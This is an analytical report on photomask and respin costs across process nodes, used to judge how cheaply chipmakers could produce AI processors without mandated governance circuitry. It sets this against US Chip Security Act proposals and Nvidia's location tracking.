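# Mask and respin costs as a measure of how easily chipmakers could leave out governance circuitry

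## Masks, respins and governance circuitry: the background

Governance circuitry is the part of a computer chip that reports, licenses or limits how people use the chip, so that a government or an international body can check or enforce a rule. Proposals for it mostly concern the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A mandate is a law, export condition or treaty term that requires such circuitry in a class of chips. Somebody may try to evade any mandate by building an ungoverned variant, a chip that does the same work but lacks working governance circuitry. The price of photomasks, the patterned plates from which a factory prints a chip, is one possible gauge of how hard that would be. Masks for older manufacturing processes are cheap, which could be used to argue that mandates on chips will not last.

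### From a design to a chip

A chip is a small rectangle of silicon, called a die, that carries up to tens of billions of transistors, or electrical switches, under a dense stack of metal wiring. Engineers first use a specialised programming language to describe what the circuit should do. Software turns the description into a network of logic gates, and the engineers then place the gates and route the wires between them to produce a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Most firms license some ready-made blocks, such as the interface to memory, instead of designing everything themselves. They also spend much of their effort on simulation, because a mistake that reaches the manufactured chip is slow and expensive to fix.

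Tape-out is when the designer sends the finished layout to the mask maker and the foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do much of the world's AI computation, designs its chips but relies on foundries, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, to make them.

A photomask is a flat plate, usually of quartz, that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. A lithography machine shines light through the mask (the newest machines reflect light off it) and projects a shrunken image onto a film-coated wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 300 mm across. The film is light-sensitive, and the machine repeats the exposure across the wafer until copies of the pattern cover it. The factory develops the film, uses it as a stencil for etching the surface or adding material, and repeats the process for the next layer. After several months, the wafer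 is full of identical dies to test, cut apart and package.

Every patterned layer of a chip needs at least one mask. Where lines are too close together to print in a single exposure, the factory splits the pattern across several masks, so a full set for one design contains dozens. One set can print thousands of wafers, so its price is part of the fixed cost, or NRE (non-recurring engineering cost), which the designer pays once regardless of how many chips are made. NRE also covers design work, licences and tools.

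A respin is a revision of a chip after tape-out that replaces some or all of its masks. The lower layers of a die form the transistors and the upper layers form the wiring. Moving or adding transistors requires replacing most of the masks, but if reconnecting transistors already on the die has the same effect, only the wiring masks need replacing. This is called a metal-only respin, and designers scatter spare gates across their chips to allow for such repairs. Disabling a function can be even simpler. If a licence check ends in a single yes-or-no signal, the designer might wire that signal permanently to "yes" and leave the check on the die with no effect.

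The designer can take that shortcut because it has the chip's source files. A copier has only the finished chip or its published behaviour, so it must either reconstruct the circuit from the silicon or design a new chip that behaves the same way.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its name is a length, such as 28 nm, that once matched the size of a feature on the chip but no longer does. The leading edge in 2026 is 3 nm and 2 nm, and "mature" here means 28 nm or older. Newer nodes fit more transistors into each square millimetre and use less energy per operation, but their mask sets cost far more. A layout drawn for one node will not work at another because the permitted widths and spacings differ. Moving a 3 nm design to 28 nm means redoing the placement, the wiring and the licensed blocks, so it is a new chip design rather than a respin.

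### What the circuitry would do

The function closest to everyday use is reporting location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its silicon and sends it back. Engineers call this kind of signed message, which proves a chip's identity and state to another party, an attestation. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives over fibre 10 milliseconds after the server sends the number, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up.

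Nvidia already runs a related system, Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as software that judges from server data and communication delays whether GPUs are where they should be. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will add physical inspections after delivery.

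A licensing function would go further, since the chip would not work without permission. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with verification before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. One way to build this is to have the chip check for a signed message that names it and carries an expiry date. Without such a message, the chip would not run, or would run slowly.

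Counting computation would help enforce rules about how much computing goes into an AI system. Suppose a rule applied to any training run above 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second completes about 2.6 × 10^21 in thirty days, so a thirty-day run would need about 39,000 such chips to reach the threshold. A meter on each chip would sign its total, and an inspector would add the totals. Congress has considered a related subject once. The original version of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have had the Commerce Department study "workload verification methods", ways of checking what kind of work a chip is doing.

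Only location reporting is in use on this scale for AI chips, and it works mainly through software. The silicon of current data-centre GPUs includes more general parts: an identity key, a start-up check that rejects firmware without the maker's signature, and counters that engineers read when they tune performance. (Firmware is low-level software that runs a device's hardware and that the maker can update without changing the silicon.) Chipmakers added these parts for security and debugging. Government-controlled licence checks and meters that the chip's owner cannot falsify are still proposals.

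### Mandates in December 2026

The Chip Security Act comes closest to a mandate in the United States. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*, records a 42–0 vote for it in the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it that month and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

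In mid-November the Act was still a bill, but *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate had already put it into its version of the annual defence authorisation act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the push to keep it there then grew stronger because of a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported, citing unnamed people, that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the Act needed to enter the final defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so enactment looked likely, but the Act was not yet law and the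 final text was not public.

The Chip Security Act's proposed hardware requirements have shrunk since the bill was introduced. Huizenga's original bill would have given Commerce 180 days to require that exported AI chips be "outfitted with" mechanisms that verify location. By 15 July 2025, a House draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the department a year, counted audits of the buyer's premises as a mechanism, and included a clause stating that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to mandate hardware-based location verification.

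The fullest recent version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June. Eastland's sources described the changes during the final negotiations as minimal, but the enacted wording could still differ. Under the June text, an exporter could comply through on-site audits, periodic statements by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, or location pings that use software or firmware. The text calls the company statements "attestations", but they are different from the signed messages a chip sends. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, and it leaves out the study of workload verification. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate of the committee's version,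 gives a similar list of audits, legal attestations or location trackers and estimates the government's cost at $12 million over 2026–2031.

If the governance mechanism is an audit or a firmware ping, a respin would remove little or nothing. A smuggler trying to avoid detection already has a finished chip, and would tamper with its software, keep it offline or lie to the auditor. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), also drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that pings are the hardest of the options to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found them the cheapest.

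The June text could still lead to hardware requirements. Commerce would have to assess stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment and again in each of the following three years, and could require them within two years of completing an assessment. If the President signed the text in December 2026, the basic rule would be due by December 2027 and the last assessment by December 2031, so a requirement for a stronger mechanism could come as late as December 2033. The clause about physical changes limits what the Act directs Commerce to do, but on its face it does not forbid the department to choose a hardware mechanism itself.

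Three other provisions affect ungoverned variants. Commerce would not have to apply the requirements to a company that only fabricates chips, so a foundry that does no design work would have no duty to look for missing mechanisms. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American firms while foreign chips outside the rule sold in "sufficient volume" and other export controls had not solved the problem. The drafters evidently thought such chips might appear. Each assessment of stronger mechanisms would also have to estimate the cost of tampering with them or getting around them at scale, and mask cost could form part of that estimate.

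### The argument from cheap masks

No author appears to have published the whole argument against mandates that starts from mask prices. The version here is assembled from parts:

1. A mask set for an older process node costs a few million dollars at most.
2. The rest of the redesign adds little to that.
3. What is cheap to leave out, somebody will leave out.
4. The resulting chip is useful for the work that the rule is meant to govern.
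5. A foundry will make it, and nobody will notice or punish it.

Therefore the mandate fails.

All five have to hold for the same chip and the same maker, and the argument is most vulnerable on this point. Mask sets are cheap at mature nodes, but the processors that lawmakers want to govern are made at or near the leading edge. A maker that stays on the governed chip's node can reuse nearly all of the design but pays leading-edge prices for masks. Moving to 28 nm makes the masks cheap, but the maker has to lay out the chip again, and the result does less work per unit of area and energy. So the evidence that the cost is low and the evidence that the chip is useful may apply to different chips.

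Who makes the chip matters as much. The original designer may be able to remove a function by changing a few wiring layers, but it is also the maker a government can most easily find and fine, and a company like Nvidia has large sales to lose. A copier beyond the government's reach has less to fear but starts without the source files. The assumption that "the rest of the redesign adds little" is therefore least plausible for the maker most willing to break the rule. A company that has never sold a governed chip could also design its own processor from the start, perhaps in a country that has no mandate. It would have nothing to remove, so the relevant figure would be the whole cost of a competitive chip, including masks.

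Low cost alone doesn't make it inevitable that chipmakers will leave out governance circuitry, because buyers must also have a motive to want chips without it. A buyer with nothing to hide may care much more about keeping the supplier's software and support than about whether a chip reports its location. The motive grows with the burden of the rule, so Foster's licensing plan would give an owner far more reason to seek out an ungoverned variant than location reporting does.

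Finally, what counts as failure depends on the rule. A rule against smuggling can be mostly effective even if some chips get through. A treaty that caps the computation in any single training run is more fragile, because one undeclared cluster of ungoverned chips could be enough to break it. The number and speed of the chips a violator would need determine whether a few million dollars for masks is a large or negligible part of the cost of breaking the rule.

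## What a mask set costs at each process node

The argument from cheap masks starts from the claim that a mask set for an older node costs a few million dollars at most. Published estimates support this, ranging from $1.2 million to $3 million at 28 nm and lower for older nodes. The price rises steeply at newer nodes, to around $10 million at 7 nm and perhaps $40 million at 3 nm, which is close to the nodes foundries use for the processors that lawmakers want to govern.

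### Why newer nodes cost more

Newer chips need more masks, and many of those masks are harder to make. Chris Mack of the lithography company Fractilia, quoted in a 2022 *Semiconductor Engineering* article on mask shortages, put the count at about 25 masks for a 180 nm chip, 50 for a 32 nm chip and 75 for a 16 nm chip. In *Economics in the 3D Era*, slides that draw on the 2020 cost model of his firm IC Knowledge, Jones attributes the growth to more complex processing and additional metal layers, which form the chip's wiring.

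Much of the rest comes from multiple patterning, which splits one layer across several masks. The best conventional lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and need two, three or four masks per layer to print the most closely spaced lines. Baas, in the University of California, Davis lecture slides *Photomasks*, lists multiple patterning and finer features as two reasons for the steep rise in cost. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask-software company D2S, recalled in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* (2026) that mask counts had passed 100 in some cases before extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography became available.

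Finer features also take longer to draw. Mask makers use lasers for coarse patterns, usually those of 130 nm or larger, and electron beams for finer ones. Many electron-beam machines expose the pattern one small shape at a time, so a more intricate mask occupies an expensive machine for longer. Even a 7 nm chip has coarse upper layers, whose masks are comparatively cheap.

The new light was extreme ultraviolet (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. One EUV exposure can replace two or three conventional ones, so it reduced the number of masks, but each EUV mask costs much more. It has to reflect light instead of letting it through, so the maker starts from a plate coated with many alternating films of silicon and molybdenum. Christopher Progler, chief technology officer of the mask maker Photronics, gave another reason in *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, a panel discussion published in 2025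 by Semiconductor Engineering. Some inspection tools work only on EUV masks, and because the industry makes few such masks, each one carries a large share of the tools' cost.

Multiple patterning is also coming to EUV, but accounts differ on whether production processes already use it. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that TSMC's 5 nm process has one EUV multi-patterning step and its 3 nm process has several, and that 2 nm processes could have more than ten unless factories adopted a new pattern-shaping tool. On the 2025 panel, Ezequiel Russell of Micron, a memory maker, said that to his knowledge every EUV process in volume production still used single patterning, though all the panellists expected that to change. Masks may also get larger. TSMC (2026) announced a plan with ASML, the Dutch company that builds EUV machines, for a pilot line by 2031 for 12-inch masks,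 up from today's 6 inches. Progler said that this would force mask makers to redesign or replace nearly every tool they use.

### Published estimates

The estimates come from people with different vantage points. Baas reproduces figures that Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, gave at an industry forum in November 2016. Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Moonwalk*, a study of when data-centre operators should build their own chips, collected costs from design tools, public disclosures and interviews with industry experts, and interpolated the rest using the usual rules for how chips scale between nodes. Lankshear (2019), who runs the custom chip design company EnSilica, gives 2018 prices from a customer's viewpoint in *The Economics of ASICs*. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) gives orders of magnitude. *The Immutable Tensor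 Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips that each run one language model, gives the most recent figure for a mature node.

| Node | Baas, AMD figures, 2016 | Khazraee and colleagues, 2017 | Lankshear, 2018 prices | Jones, 2020 | SemiAnalysis, 2022 | *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | – | $65,000 | – | $43,000 | – | – |
| 180 nm | – | $105,000 | under $100,000 | – | – | – |
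| 130 nm | – | $290,000 | – | – | – | – |
| 90 nm | – | $560,000 | – | $165,000 | hundreds of thousands | – |
| 65 nm | – | $700,000 | $500,000 | – | hundreds of thousands | – |
| 40 nm | – | $1.25 million | $800,000 | – | – | – |
| 28 nm | $2 million | $2.25 million | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | over $1 million | $2–3 million |
| 14/16 nm | $4 million | $5.7 million | – | – | – | – |
| 7 nm | $8–10 million | – | – | $10.5 million | over $10 million | – |
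| 3 nm | – | – | – | – | approaching $40 million | – |

No estimate for a 2 nm set appears to be public. The closest thing to a recent leading-edge figure comes from Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, in Semiconductor Engineering's 2025 article *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?* He passed on a colleague's view that a mask set of $10 million to $20 million is "just a tax" on a complex logic chip whose design may cost hundreds of millions, but he did not name a node. That range is well below SemiAnalysis' figure for 3 nm, which was a forecast when published, so a 3 nm set could plausibly cost anything from about $15 million to $40 million.

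### Why the estimates disagree

The highest figure for 28 nm is two and a half times the lowest, mostly because the figures date from different years and masks get cheaper as a node ages. Lankshear put the 2018 price of a 28 nm set at half its launch price and that of a 55/65 nm set at about a third, which implies launch prices of around $3 million and $1.5 million. Progler recalled that 45 nm sets cost over a million dollars at launch and said they cost "far less now". AnySilicon's *Semiconductor Wafer Mask Costs*, a trade guide, says that masks for nodes in general get cheaper with age. Prices fall partly because of competition and better yields in the mask shop.

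Estimates for a 28 nm mask set fell from about $2 million in 2016 to $1.2 million in 2020. The 2025 figure breaks this pattern, but it is a round number from a paper about something else, and it is closer to the launch price than to what a node in its second decade should cost. A price between $1 million and $2 million is a better guess for 2026.

Mask sets at newer nodes should eventually get cheaper too. If the price of a 7 nm set fell by half, as the price of a 28 nm set did, it would be about $5 million, and the argument's "few million dollars" would apply to a much more capable chip. Progler expects EUV masks to follow the path of earlier nodes but thinks the industry is still early in that process. The comparison is also inexact because EUV masks wear out and need replacing more often than older masks.

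The estimates disagree partly because Jones models what it costs a factory to make wafers and masks, while Lankshear describes what a chip designer pays, which has to cover the margins of everyone in between. Bud Caverly of the mask maker Toppan told Semiconductor Engineering in 2022 that a 65 nm mask made on new equipment would cost over $6,000 to produce, and that adding a normal profit would bring it well above the going price. If a 65 nm chip needs about 40 masks, a number between Mack's counts for 180 nm and 32 nm, the set would cost about $240,000 to make. That is half of what Lankshear quotes to customers and a third of Khazraee and colleagues' estimate. A foundry's own charges could explain the difference, though neither source breaks its figure down.

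The estimates also price different chips. Khazraee and colleagues assumed nine metal layers wherever the process allowed it, and fewer at 180 nm and 250 nm. A simpler chip with five or six layers would need fewer masks, so its mask set would cost less. The widest gap in the table is at 90 nm, where their figure is more than three times Jones's, and the three-year difference in date cannot explain all of it. A firm that orders one set presumably also pays more per set than a large customer that orders dozens, which would matter for a small company making a single ungoverned variant.

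These uncertainties don't undermine the first premise, because even the highest estimate for 28 nm is $3 million, and every published figure for 40 nm or older is under $1.3 million.

### What masks add to each wafer

The masks' share of each wafer's cost depends on how many wafers the maker prints with the set. Jones compares the cost per wafer when a set prints 100 wafers with the cost when it prints 100,000. The smaller run costs 1.42 times as much per wafer at 250 nm, twice as much at 90 nm, 5.04 times as much at 28 nm and 18.05 times as much at 7 nm.

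These ratios can be turned back into dollars. Let W be the cost of making one 28 nm wafer without counting masks. A $1.2 million set adds $12,000 to each of 100 wafers and $12 to each of 100,000, so

(W + 12,000) / (W + 12) = 5.04

and W comes to about $3,000. In the short run, then, each wafer costs about $15,000, of which the masks account for four-fifths. The same calculation at 7 nm gives about $6,000 for the wafer and $111,000 with masks. The masks cost as much as the wafers themselves until the maker has printed about 400 wafers at 28 nm, or about 1,700 at 7 nm. All of this leaves out design, as Jones points out.

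The number of wafers that cost as much as a mask set is similar at the leading edge. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that a 2 nm wafer would sell for $30,000. If a 2 nm mask set cost $40 million, SemiAnalysis' figure for the previous node, it would cost as much as about 1,300 wafers.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* works through an example of a large 520 mm² die made at 28 nm. A wafer holds about 115 such dies, of which 86 work if the yield is 75 per cent, so 10,000 chips need fewer than 120 wafers. Each chip costs $64 to make, package and test. The mask set costs $2.5 million, which adds $250 to each chip in a run of 10,000, $25 in a run of 100,000 and $2.50 in a run of a million. The calculation leaves out other fixed costs, such as design work and licences.

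A secret maker who wants 10,000 chips therefore pays far more per chip than a commercial producer, but the total is still small. On Jones's figures, 100 wafers cost about $1.5 million at 28 nm and about $11 million at 7 nm, including masks. A maker who isn't producing the chips to sell at a profit would care more about that total than about the cost per chip.

Mask costs can be a burden even for a rich buyer if the order is tiny. Levinson told the 2026 panel about a client whose customer made chips for the American military. There are only 19 B-2 bombers, so upgrading the whole fleet's electronics might take 19 chips and some spares, and the cost of masks was a problem even there.

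EUV masks also have a running cost because they wear out. Russell said that Micron doesn't use pellicles, the thin films that protect a mask from dust, because they slow its EUV machines too much. It therefore cleans its masks more often and keeps duplicates so its machines can keep running while a mask is being cleaned. This adds little to the cost of making 100 wafers, but a producer of 100,000 would have to buy some masks several times.

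### Replacing only some of the masks

The figures so far are for a complete set, but a designer who already owns masks for a governed chip can make a metal-only respin and buy far fewer. *Reducing the ASIC NRE*, a page by the Texas chip company Tekmos, gives an example from an old node, a basic 180 nm process that uses 24 masks. Tekmos keeps part-finished wafers in stock and customises them with three or four metal layers, which takes six to eight masks, including those for the vertical connections between layers. That cuts the mask bill by 66 to 75 per cent.

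SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that the most advanced chips use more than 60 lithography layers, each with its own mask. A $40 million set of 60 masks averages about $670,000 a mask, so six to eight masks would cost roughly $4 million to $5 million. The true figure depends on which layers change, because the lowest wiring layers need the most expensive masks and the top ones need cheap, coarse masks.

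If the governance circuit can be left out by replacing only some of the masks, the designer of a 3 nm chip could do so for two or three times the price of a full 28 nm set and keep the chip's full performance. The price of a complete leading-edge set therefore greatly overstates the obstacle for that designer, though not for a copier, who has no masks to reuse.

A chipmaker might even avoid new masks entirely. Tekmos offers design merges, in which several designs share one die and the factory selects one during packaging by connecting only certain pads. If a chipmaker built governed and ungoverned modes into the same die, the second version would add nothing to the mask cost. Tekmos warns that merges are complicated, but the difficulties it describes come mostly from fitting unrelated circuits to the same pins. Adding a mode that only bypasses a licence check would be much simpler.

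### Sharing masks

A chipmaker without masks can share the cost of a set with others. On a multi-project wafer, or shuttle, the foundry puts several customers' designs side by side on one mask set and gives each customer the dies that carry its design. Tekmos describes a typical arrangement in which a 20 × 20 mm field is divided into 5 × 5 mm squares. Each customer gets one wafer, which yields 50 to 100 untested dies, for about an eighth of the cost of a mask set plus one batch of wafers.

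Shuttle prices at 28 nm are usually quoted privately, but that ratio allows a rough estimate. Lankshear gives $1.5 million for masks, and *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* gives $4,500 per wafer. Applying the ratio to the combined cost of the masks and 25 wafers, a place on a shuttle would cost about $200,000.

A shuttle run provides very little silicon. Fifty dies of 25 mm² have a smaller combined area than three of the 520 mm² dies in the example above. Tekmos says that customers can order additional shuttle wafers but that the total stays below a few hundred parts. A 520 mm² AI processor would not fit, because the entire shared field is only 400 mm². Customers wait about four months for parts, including one or two months for the next available run.

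Shuttle runs are more restricted still at 28 nm. AnySilicon's *28nm Wafer & MPW Cost Explained* describes few runs, strict limits on die size and fixed schedules, so that missing one window can add months to a project. It recommends shuttles for confirming a design that is already stable. The maker of an ungoverned variant could use one this way, testing a small portion of the chip for a few hundred thousand dollars before paying for a full mask set. This would look like ordinary practice. Fujimura said on the 2025 panel that new AI chip companies usually prove their designs on a cheaper node before they consider an EUV one.

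Another option, the multi-layer mask, puts four layers of one design on a single plate. The maker buys about a quarter as many plates, but each layer gets a quarter of the field and each wafer takes four times as long to expose. Tekmos puts the break-even point at about 35 wafers, or around 35,000 units of a small 5 × 5 mm chip. A quarter of the field is too small for big dies, which are also hard to fit on a shuttle.

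### Writing wafers without masks

An electron beam can also draw the pattern straight onto the film on the wafer. Research laboratories do this routinely for small numbers of devices, and it removes the mask bill altogether. The obstacle is speed. The film needs a certain electric charge on each square centimetre before it reacts, so the shortest possible writing time is

t = D × A / I

where D is the required charge per unit area, A the area to expose and I the beam current. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 700 cm². Suppose the film needs 30 microcoulombs per cm², half the wafer needs exposing, and the beam carries one microampere. Then one layer takes about 10,500 seconds, or three hours, before any allowance for moving the wafer and steadying the beam. A modern optical machine exposes more than 200 wafers in one hour.

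A stronger beam would write faster, but electrons repel one another, so a dense beam spreads and blurs fine lines. At three hours a layer, a chip with 50 layers needs 150 hours of beam time per wafer. The 116 wafers in the example of 10,000 chips would occupy a single machine for about two years. The Dutch company Mapper Lithography tried to overcome this limit with thousands of parallel beams and went bankrupt in 2018.

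Direct writing makes more sense for a few layers than for a whole chip. Someone who already had masks for a governed chip could print most layers with them and use the beam only for the one or two wiring layers that differ. This would save the price of new masks for those layers, which is small at a mature node, but add several hours of beam time per wafer.

### Whether masks are in short supply

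Chipmakers also need a mask shop with room for the order, which was a concern in 2022, when Semiconductor Engineering reported tight capacity, rising prices and slower deliveries for masks at 28 nm and older. Mask makers were using old machines, some of them beyond repair, and earned too little on mature masks to replace them. Toppan estimated that replacing outdated mask-making tools would cost $1 billion to $2 billion over ten years. Levinson wrote in 2025 that a new $20 million tool, written off over five years, adds about $500 an hour to the cost of the masks it makes. Masks for old nodes are cheap partly because the equipment was paid for long ago, and that advantage will shrink as the tools wear out.

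By 2026 the bottleneck had moved to chip factories. In May Photronics (2026) reported that customers had postponed some new designs, in part because the factories were too full to take them. Its sales of chip masks that quarter fell by 5 per cent from a year earlier, which would be unlikely if masks were in short supply. In August Photronics (2026) reported that some of the postponed designs had come through and that chip-mask sales had recovered by 5 per cent.

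Memory makers seem to be short of in-house mask capacity. Wang (2026), in *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*, reports that they now outsource conventional masks, which they had long avoided for fear of leaking designs, but still make the most advanced EUV masks themselves. Tekscend, formerly Toppan's mask business, sells masks and so has an interest in describing strong demand. If the trend continues, it will fill some of the capacity that a small customer would otherwise use, but nobody has reported a general shortage of mature masks in 2026.

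Wafers are the tighter market, and how tight depends on wafer size. According to Evertiq's *Mature-node foundry prices set to rise as AI demand tightens capacity* (2026), the research firm TrendForce expected the ten largest foundries to run their 8-inch (200 mm) wafer lines at close to 90 per cent of capacity that year, up from around 80 per cent in 2025. Those lines make the oldest kinds of chip. Foundries make 28 nm chips on 12-inch (300 mm) wafers, where TrendForce saw no severe shortage, although TSMC planned to cut its mature-node capacity over one to three years. Chinese foundries account for nearly 70 per cent of the new 12-inch mature-node capacity.

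TrendForce's later figures, in UDN's *產能排擠、大廠減產加劇 晶圓代工成熟製程漲價效應延至2027年*, show 8-inch wafer prices up by 5 to 15 per cent and foundries seeking rises of 5 to 10 per cent on some 12-inch processes between the second and third quarters of 2026. A 10 per cent rise on an order of 100 wafers at $4,500 each adds $45,000, which is small next to the price of a 28 nm mask set. The buyer is likely to find it harder to get a place in the factory's schedule than to pay the increase.

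## What an ungoverned variant costs in full

The argument that cheap masks make governance circuitry easy to leave out assumes that the rest of the redesign adds little to the price of the masks. This depends mainly on how much of the governed chip the maker can reuse. The original designer can reuse nearly all of it. It may be able to change a setting on finished chips, replace only the wiring masks, or replace the whole mask set while keeping its design files. A company copying the chip doesn't have those files and must design a new chip. These four routes cost from $1 million or less for a changed setting to several hundred million dollars for a new design at the leading edge.

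### Changing a setting after manufacture

Chipmakers often sell one die as several products. During testing they can permanently switch off parts of a die to work around a defect or to create a slower, cheaper model. If a company built governance circuitry that it could activate for only some customers, its ungoverned variant would need no new masks.

Nvidia's export versions show how quickly a chipmaker can adapt a product to a government rule. In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 AI processors to China. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 whose links to other chips carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and said production had started in the third quarter. That left at most two months, and a factory usually needs longer to make finished wafers from new masks. The speeds also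 fit, because the A100 has twelve links of 50 gigabytes a second each, and eight of them would give 400. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that Nvidia used the existing die with some links switched off.

For the company that controls the factory settings, making an ungoverned variant would take similar work to making the A800, although the A800 gained a restriction and the variant would lack one. The company has to prepare and test a second version of the product and its firmware. Khazraee and colleagues' model of fixed costs, which uses 2016 salaries in San Diego, gives a rough price for that labour. With overheads and software licences, a month's work costs about $20,000 for a front-end engineer, who writes and tests the description of the circuit. It costs about $33,000, including $20,000 for software, for a back-end engineer, who turns the description into a layout. Ten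 engineers working for three months would therefore cost between $0.6 million and $1 million. Salaries have risen since, but the total would still be tiny for a company that sells AI processors.

This route is open only if the designer gave the circuitry an "off" setting in the first place.

### Replacing only the wiring masks

If the chip has no such setting, the designer may still be able to change only the wiring and keep the same transistors. At 3 nm, the six to eight new masks would cost very roughly $4 million to $5 million. A 28 nm set costs about $1.5 million for about 50 masks, an average of $30,000 each, so six to eight would cost around $200,000.

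Labour and test wafers add to the cost of the masks. Suppose 50 engineers spend three months on the change at 3 nm. At an average of $26,000 a month each, they would cost about $4 million. A batch of 25 wafers at $30,000 each, the reported price for 2 nm, would add $0.75 million, bringing the total to around $9 million. A 28 nm chip is simpler, and ten engineer-months and a batch of wafers would bring the total to about $0.6 million. Both staffing figures are guesses, but even with three times as many engineers, a metal-only respin would cost far less than a new design.

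A metal-only respin also saves time. Reed (2016), in *Gate Array Architectures*, put the cycle at three to four weeks for the part-finished 180 nm wafers that Tekmos stocks, compared with four months for a shuttle run. A metal-only respin of a leading-edge chip would take longer, because the chip has many more wiring layers and each needs several processing steps, but it would still skip the work on the transistors. Large designers often keep some part-finished wafers in reserve in case they find a fault, and they could also use those wafers to make a variant.

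The technical risk is low because the designer has already made and tested the transistors underneath. The main uncertainty is whether the change can be made in the wiring alone, which is less likely if the governance circuitry is spread through the chip.

### Replacing the whole mask set

A full respin lets the designer leave a block out, use the space for something else and rearrange what remains. The company has to pay for nearly every mask again, at perhaps $15 million to $40 million for a 3 nm chip, and its engineers have to redo at least part of the layout.

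A chip's designer would not have to redo the whole design to make an ungoverned variant. In a Semiconductor Engineering article on the cost of advanced chips, Isadore Katz of Siemens, which sells chip-design software, said that a company like Nvidia or Qualcomm takes one architecture to a new process node and then develops a family of chips from it. An ungoverned variant made from the designer's own files would be another member of such a family. Nvidia also develops many of its circuit blocks in-house, so it would pay few licence fees.

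Checking the altered chip design takes more effort than deleting the circuit. Verification means testing, mostly in simulation, that a design meets its specification. Nick Ilyadis of the chip company Achronix told Semiconductor Engineering that engineers keep running the baseline tests from earlier generations and add tests for each new function. A variant with a function missing would need few new tests, but engineers would have to rerun the old ones to check that nothing else depended on it. At the leading edge this takes a big team. Two hundred engineers working for six months would cost about $32 million at the same average rate, as much as the masks.

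Companies already produce variants at this pace for ordinary reasons. Matt Graham of Cadence, another design-software company, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some customers had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year because products had become more specialised. One more version would be routine for such a company.

### Designing a new chip

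A copier has to pay for everything, and Khazraee and colleagues' model breaks the fixed cost into parts. Front-end labour depends on how complicated the circuit is and hardly changes with the process node. Back-end labour depends on how difficult the node is to lay out and on the number of distinct logic gates, the basic units of a circuit. The model also includes design software, licences for ready-made blocks, $105,000 for designing the package that holds the die, one mask set, the circuit board, and the software that connects the chip to a data centre.

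Khazraee and colleagues based their deep-learning chip on DaDianNao, a published academic design for running neural networks. They estimated the front-end labour from the published description and their own experience with similar chips, without building the chip. The design repeats one unit several times on each die, so engineers lay the unit out once and copy it. The total fixed cost is $3.3 million at 40 nm, $4.3 million at 28 nm and $8.6 million at 16 nm.

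Totals rebuilt from the model's inputs match the published figures to within about 2 per cent if the chipmaker licenses a fast link to neighbouring chips, a clock generator and a library of standard cells.

| Item, in millions of dollars | 40 nm | 28 nm | 16 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 1.25 | 2.25 | 5.70 |
| Licensed blocks | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| Back-end labour and software | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
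| Front-end labour and software | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Package design | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Circuit board and connecting software | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rebuilt total | 3.26 | 4.39 | 8.63 |
| Published total | 3.26 | 4.30 | 8.62 |

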